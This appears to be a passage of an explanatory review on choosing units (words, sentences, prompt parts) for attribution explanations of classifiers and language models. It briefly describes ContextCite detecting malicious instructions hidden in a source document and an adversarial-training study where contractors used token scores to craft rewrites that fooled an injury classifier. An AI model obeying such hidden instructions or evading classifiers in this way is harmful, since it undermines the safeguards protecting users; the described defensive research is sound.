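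Switching from words to sentences increased agreement most when SHAP was run ten times on the same text and model. The typical overlap between runs rose by 62 to 67 points on film reviews and by 12 to 36 points on Wikipedia. For a ten-sentence review, SHAP drew about 2,070 coalitions, twice the 1,024 that exist, so random sampling could cause little variation between runs.

Adding up token scores doesn't give the same benefit. When Zafar and colleagues computed sentence scores this way, the overlap between runs changed by −17 to +13 points compared with words. On film reviews, it fell slightly or stayed level for all four models. A product that colours whole sentences based on unstable token scores will look tidier but won't be more reliable.

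### Sentences take more text with them

Words did better in one of Zafar and colleagues' own tests. They recorded how much of a text they had to delete, highest-scoring parts first, before the classifier changed its answer. The table shows the averages for BERT with SHAP scores.

| Texts | Deleting words | Deleting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 15% | 61% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% |
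| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% |

Deleting a sentence also removes its neutral words, so some difference is inevitable. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the difference also arises because the important words are often spread throughout a review. In one of their examples, a viewer complains about a television programme throughout the review. Word highlights mark many of these complaints, while a sentence highlight limited to 10% of the text marks only one place. The sentence is easier to read, but it doesn't show how much other evidence the classifier has.

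### Finding the sentence that contains the answer

Rychener and colleagues built an explainer called GUTEK that works only with sentences:

1. Split the text into sentences.
2. Make altered copies, starting with those that lack the fewest sentences.
3. Run the model on each copy and fit a linear model with one coefficient per sentence. The coefficients are the scores.

In earlier measurements, removing a sentence changed BERT's representation of a text less than removing the same number of scattered words, so copies with whole sentences removed should also be less unusual inputs for the classifier.

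GUTEK was tested on QUACKIE, a benchmark built from question-answering data. A model has to judge whether a passage answers a question, and the benchmark assumes that the sentence containing the answer is the important one. This avoids asking people which words look important. For LIME, the test adds up the word scores in each sentence.

| Method | Altered copies | Overlap with the right sentence | Rank of the right sentence | Signal-to-noise |
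|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK | 10 | 88.6 | 90.8 | 39.5 |
| LIME | 10 | 37.7 | 50.3 | 39.2 |
| LIME | 100 | 58.0 | 66.5 | 39.3 |

Higher is better in the last three columns. On a second type of model, overlap was 90.5 for GUTEK, 38.5 for LIME with ten copies and 69.9 for LIME with a hundred.

The passages average 138 words in about five sentences, so ten perturbed copies are plenty for GUTEK but far too few for LIME. GUTEK can remove each sentence alone and still have several copies left for removing pairs, whereas LIME has to estimate scores for dozens of words from ten outputs. LIME narrows the gap slightly with more copies, but Rychener and colleagues report that, on a random subset of the passages, GUTEK still did better than LIME with 1,000 copies.

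The benchmark also suits GUTEK because its correct answers are sentences, so LIME gets no credit for finding the right word. If LIME gave a high score to the one date that answers the question but also gave small, noisy scores to 40 words in another sentence, the other sentence could have the higher total score.

Both methods had about the same signal-to-noise ratio, which is the square of the right sentence's score divided by the variance of the other sentences' scores. Rychener and colleagues suspect that LIME benefits from the lasso, which sets many small scores to zero and so reduces the variance.

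They suggest that words may work better than sentences for tweets, and that paragraphs may work better for long texts whose sentences depend heavily on one another.

They also give an example of the context that sentences add. In a negative film review, LIME and GUTEK both pick out "worst", but GUTEK's sentence shows that the reviewer meant the worst villain rather than the worst screenplay. This helps people understand the review, but it may mislead them into thinking that the classifier understood the sentence too. The classifier was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) using word frequencies. If it counted only single words, it had no information about what "worst" described.

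### How readers misjudge coloured words

Even when the scores are accurate, readers may interpret a display differently than its designer intended. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 7, how important one word in each of 150 Wikipedia sentences was to a model. The words were coloured, with a stronger colour meaning a higher score. The participants believed that the model was checking facts. The colours were random for 64 participants and came from SHAP for the other 36.

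If readers took the colours at face value, the rating for a word would depend only on its own colour. One of the sentences says that a company has had its headquarters in "New York since its IPO". With random colours, Jacovi and colleagues found two opposite effects:

- A strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important. This happened when the word on the left belonged to the same phrase and the rated word had a medium score.
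- A strongly coloured neighbour outside the phrase, such as "since", could make "York" seem less important by contrast.

The colours of neighbouring words probably have only small effects on how readers rate a word. The word's own colour was by far the best predictor of its rating. Jacovi and colleagues tested four neighbour effects with random colours. Three had p-values below 0.05, but two of those were 0.038 and 0.049. After a standard correction for four tests, only the contrast effect from a left neighbour outside the phrase would remain significant.

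The pattern also changed with SHAP scores, where the word to the right influenced readers if both words were in the same phrase. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because nearby words have related SHAP scores. The study is more useful as evidence that neighbouring words can bias readers than as a guide to correcting the bias.

Word length had a clearer effect on the ratings than neighbouring words did. This confirmed earlier findings that readers may rate longer words as more important, so a display could mislead them even if every word had the right colour.

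If "New York" were scored as one unit, readers would not have to combine two colours. The contrast with the next unit might remain, however, and a longer unit might seem more important because it covers more of the screen.

A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps people predict the model's answers. Hase and Bansal ran this test in 2020 with film reviews and tables of personal data. Participants first studied examples of a classifier's answers and predicted its answers to new inputs. They then saw explanations for the examples and predicted again. LIME clearly helped with the tables, but the study found no clear evidence that it helped with text.

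### Sentences as sources

Units larger than tokens are most useful when a language model answers from a long document, because the reader often wants to know where a statement came from. *ContextCite* can explain a single sentence of the answer, and it usually divides the source document into sentences too.

In one example, Llama-3-8B describes the weather in Antarctica in January, using a 98-sentence Wikipedia article. An attribution method makes 32 altered copies of the article, each with a random selection of its sentences, and fits a sparse linear model to the log-odds of the original answer. Two sentences get scores of 58.1 and 33.9, and the next highest gets 3.06.

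According to one of the two high-scoring sentences, monthly average temperatures at McMurdo Station range from −26 °C in August to −3 °C in January. The model answered that temperatures there range from −26 °C to −3 °C in January. A reader who follows the score to the sentence can see the mistake at once, which would be harder if the scores were scattered across the whole article.

The score cannot show how the mistake happened. The model may have overlooked "in August", or it may have misread the whole range. To find out, someone would have to change those words and run the model again.

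The method works with so few runs because most statements depend on few sentences. *ContextCite* counts a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changes the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. By this count, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences in news summaries and at most 6 in answers based on Wikipedia. The count misses facts that appear twice, because removing one copy leaves the other.

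*ContextCite* also tested whether its scores could reveal malicious instructions hidden in a document. The sentence with the instruction had the highest score more than 95% of the time. A security team that wants to delete the instruction needs the whole sentence, so scoring its individual words would add little.

Larger units don't solve the problem of repeated information. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) scores passages, parts of prompts and turns in a conversation, and warns that repeated facts can make attributions misleading. To address this, it gives a unit credit only for information that the model could not recover from the rest of the context. By this rule, two passages containing the same date should both get little credit, as they do with leave-one-out.

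### Parts of a programming task

Programmers may need units that match the parts of a request, rather than words or sentences. A request for code can contain a general description, a rule about upper and lower case, and an instruction for empty files, and a programmer will want to know whether the model took each one into account. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) introduces FeatureSHAP to score parts like these.

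For requests in ordinary language, GPT-4.1 mini divides the text into parts without changing a word. For source code, a parser separates the function's header from each of its main statements. FeatureSHAP then removes parts, reruns the model being explained, and measures how similar the new answers are to the original.

Using a language model to choose the units adds another source of error. Vitale and colleagues ran the splitter ten times on each of 1,140 requests. On average, the most common division appeared in 86% of the runs, but for some requests it appeared in only 20%. When the division changes, the scores refer to different pieces of text, so they are no longer comparable.

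The splitter's divisions of the requests were fairly close to a person's. It scored 0.121 on a measure of disagreement where zero means perfect agreement, compared with 0.259 for splitting at sentence boundaries. The person was one of FeatureSHAP's developers, though, so other programmers might divide the requests differently.

Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with TokenSHAP, which scores every token of a prompt by how the answer changes. They added an irrelevant sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. That sentence should then get a score near zero out of a total of 1. The table shows the range of average scores over four models.

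| Method | Writing code | Summarising code |
|---|---|---|
| FeatureSHAP | 0.010–0.029 | 0.017–0.049 |
| TokenSHAP, added up over the sentence | 0.044–0.102 | 0.041–0.097 |
| Random scores | 0.161–0.180 | 0.173–0.194 |

FeatureSHAP does best, but the test almost guarantees it. To save time, Vitale and colleagues used only about seven altered prompts per request when the model wrote code, roughly enough to leave out each part once. Leaving out the zebra sentence restores the original prompt, which they had already checked gives the same output. TokenSHAP removes single words from the sentence, and they did not check whether the garbled remainder affects the output.

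FeatureSHAP's savings in time and money are more convincing. For code generation with GPT-4.1 nano, it took about 15 seconds and $0.002 per explanation, compared with 51 seconds and $0.015 for TokenSHAP, which needed about 142 altered prompts.

Vitale and colleagues also asked 37 people, mostly students and researchers, to rate six FeatureSHAP explanations. The median rating was 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and usefulness. The participants never saw token scores for the same requests, so the survey cannot show that larger units are better. Like Monteiro Paes and colleagues' user study, it measured how faithful the explanations seemed to participants.

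One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well but missed the others. A low score is easy to misread because it may mean either that the model ignored a requirement or that it would have met the requirement without being told. The programmer has to check the code to find out which.

### Learning which words to show

Another option is to keep words as the unit but show only a few that belong together. *Explaining Black-Box Language Models* (Hwang, Lee and Lee, 2026) trains a separate program to select a small set of informative words from each text. During training, the program tries different selections and learns to favour those that earn a higher reward, so it doesn't need gradients from the model it explains. A graph of relations within the text steers it towards words that form a coherent group.

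Most of the computation happens during training. Once trained, the program selects the words in a single step, without a new search for each text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) applies a similar approach to sentences in a prompt, and its method needs no further queries to the language model after training. The method works with modest training data for a single task, but long and complex prompts would need a larger system trained on more tasks.

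Hwang and colleagues report that their selections are more informative than those of earlier methods and agree better with linguistically important cues. But if a classifier relies on something odd, such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup headers, a program that favors coherent phrases could skip it and show something more sensible. A set of selected words also doesn't show which words counted for the answer and which against it.

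### What a sentence score leaves out

A sentence score cannot show which word mattered. Suppose a classifier adds up word weights, and a review contains the sentence "The plot is dull, but the acting is superb." If "dull" contributes −1.4 and "superb" contributes +1.5, the sentence scores +0.1 and looks unimportant, although it contains two of the words with the largest weights in the review.

The missing detail matters most when a single word causes the problem. If a classifier marks a comment as abusive because it names a religion, a moderator can't tell from a high score for the whole comment whether the name or an insult next to it caused the result.

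A program can look for important sentences first and then score the words inside them, as MExGen does. Rychener and colleagues point out that this reduces the number of combinations to test but brings back the unnatural texts, because the second stage still removes single words. The program also skips any sentence whose positive and negative words cancel out, such as the one about the plot and the acting.

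### Could readers learn as much from examples?

People might learn just as much from a model's answers to a set of test inputs as from any of these displays. They can collect a classifier's mistakes and look for what the mistakes have in common without any attribution scores. In the newsgroup data, a word count would have shown that "Posting" occurred almost only in one class. Attributions also describe only the inputs someone chose to explain, so they are a poor guide to how the model will treat very different ones.

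Hase and Bansal's experiment gives this doubt some support. Their participants had already seen examples of the classifier's answers, and LIME's scores then gave no clear improvement on text. Zafar and colleagues compared highlights with plain text but didn't test whether a few examples of the classifier's answers would have helped their workers more.

In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), token scores helped people discover new failures in a classifier meant to detect passages that describe injuries. Contractors rewrote passages so that they still described an injury but the classifier accepted them as harmless. The contractors used token scores to find changes that were likely to fool the classifier.

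The researchers then trained new classifiers on such rewrites, and later classifiers missed fewer of the rewrites that contractors had aimed at other classifiers. One researcher also rated ten of the rewrites that got past each classifier, without knowing which classifier they had fooled. Those that fooled the more heavily trained classifiers seemed somewhat less severe. These results measure the benefit of the training, not how much the token scores contributed.

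The method took a lot of human work and could find only errors close to an existing passage. A varied set of test examples might reveal a kind of injury that none of the starting passages resembled.

Within those limits, the contractors could make good use of imperfect scores because their software accepted a rewrite only if it fooled the classifier. A misleading score could waste an attempt, but it couldn't lead them to report an error that didn't exist. They also needed scores for individual words, because a score for the whole sentence wouldn't have shown them which word to change.
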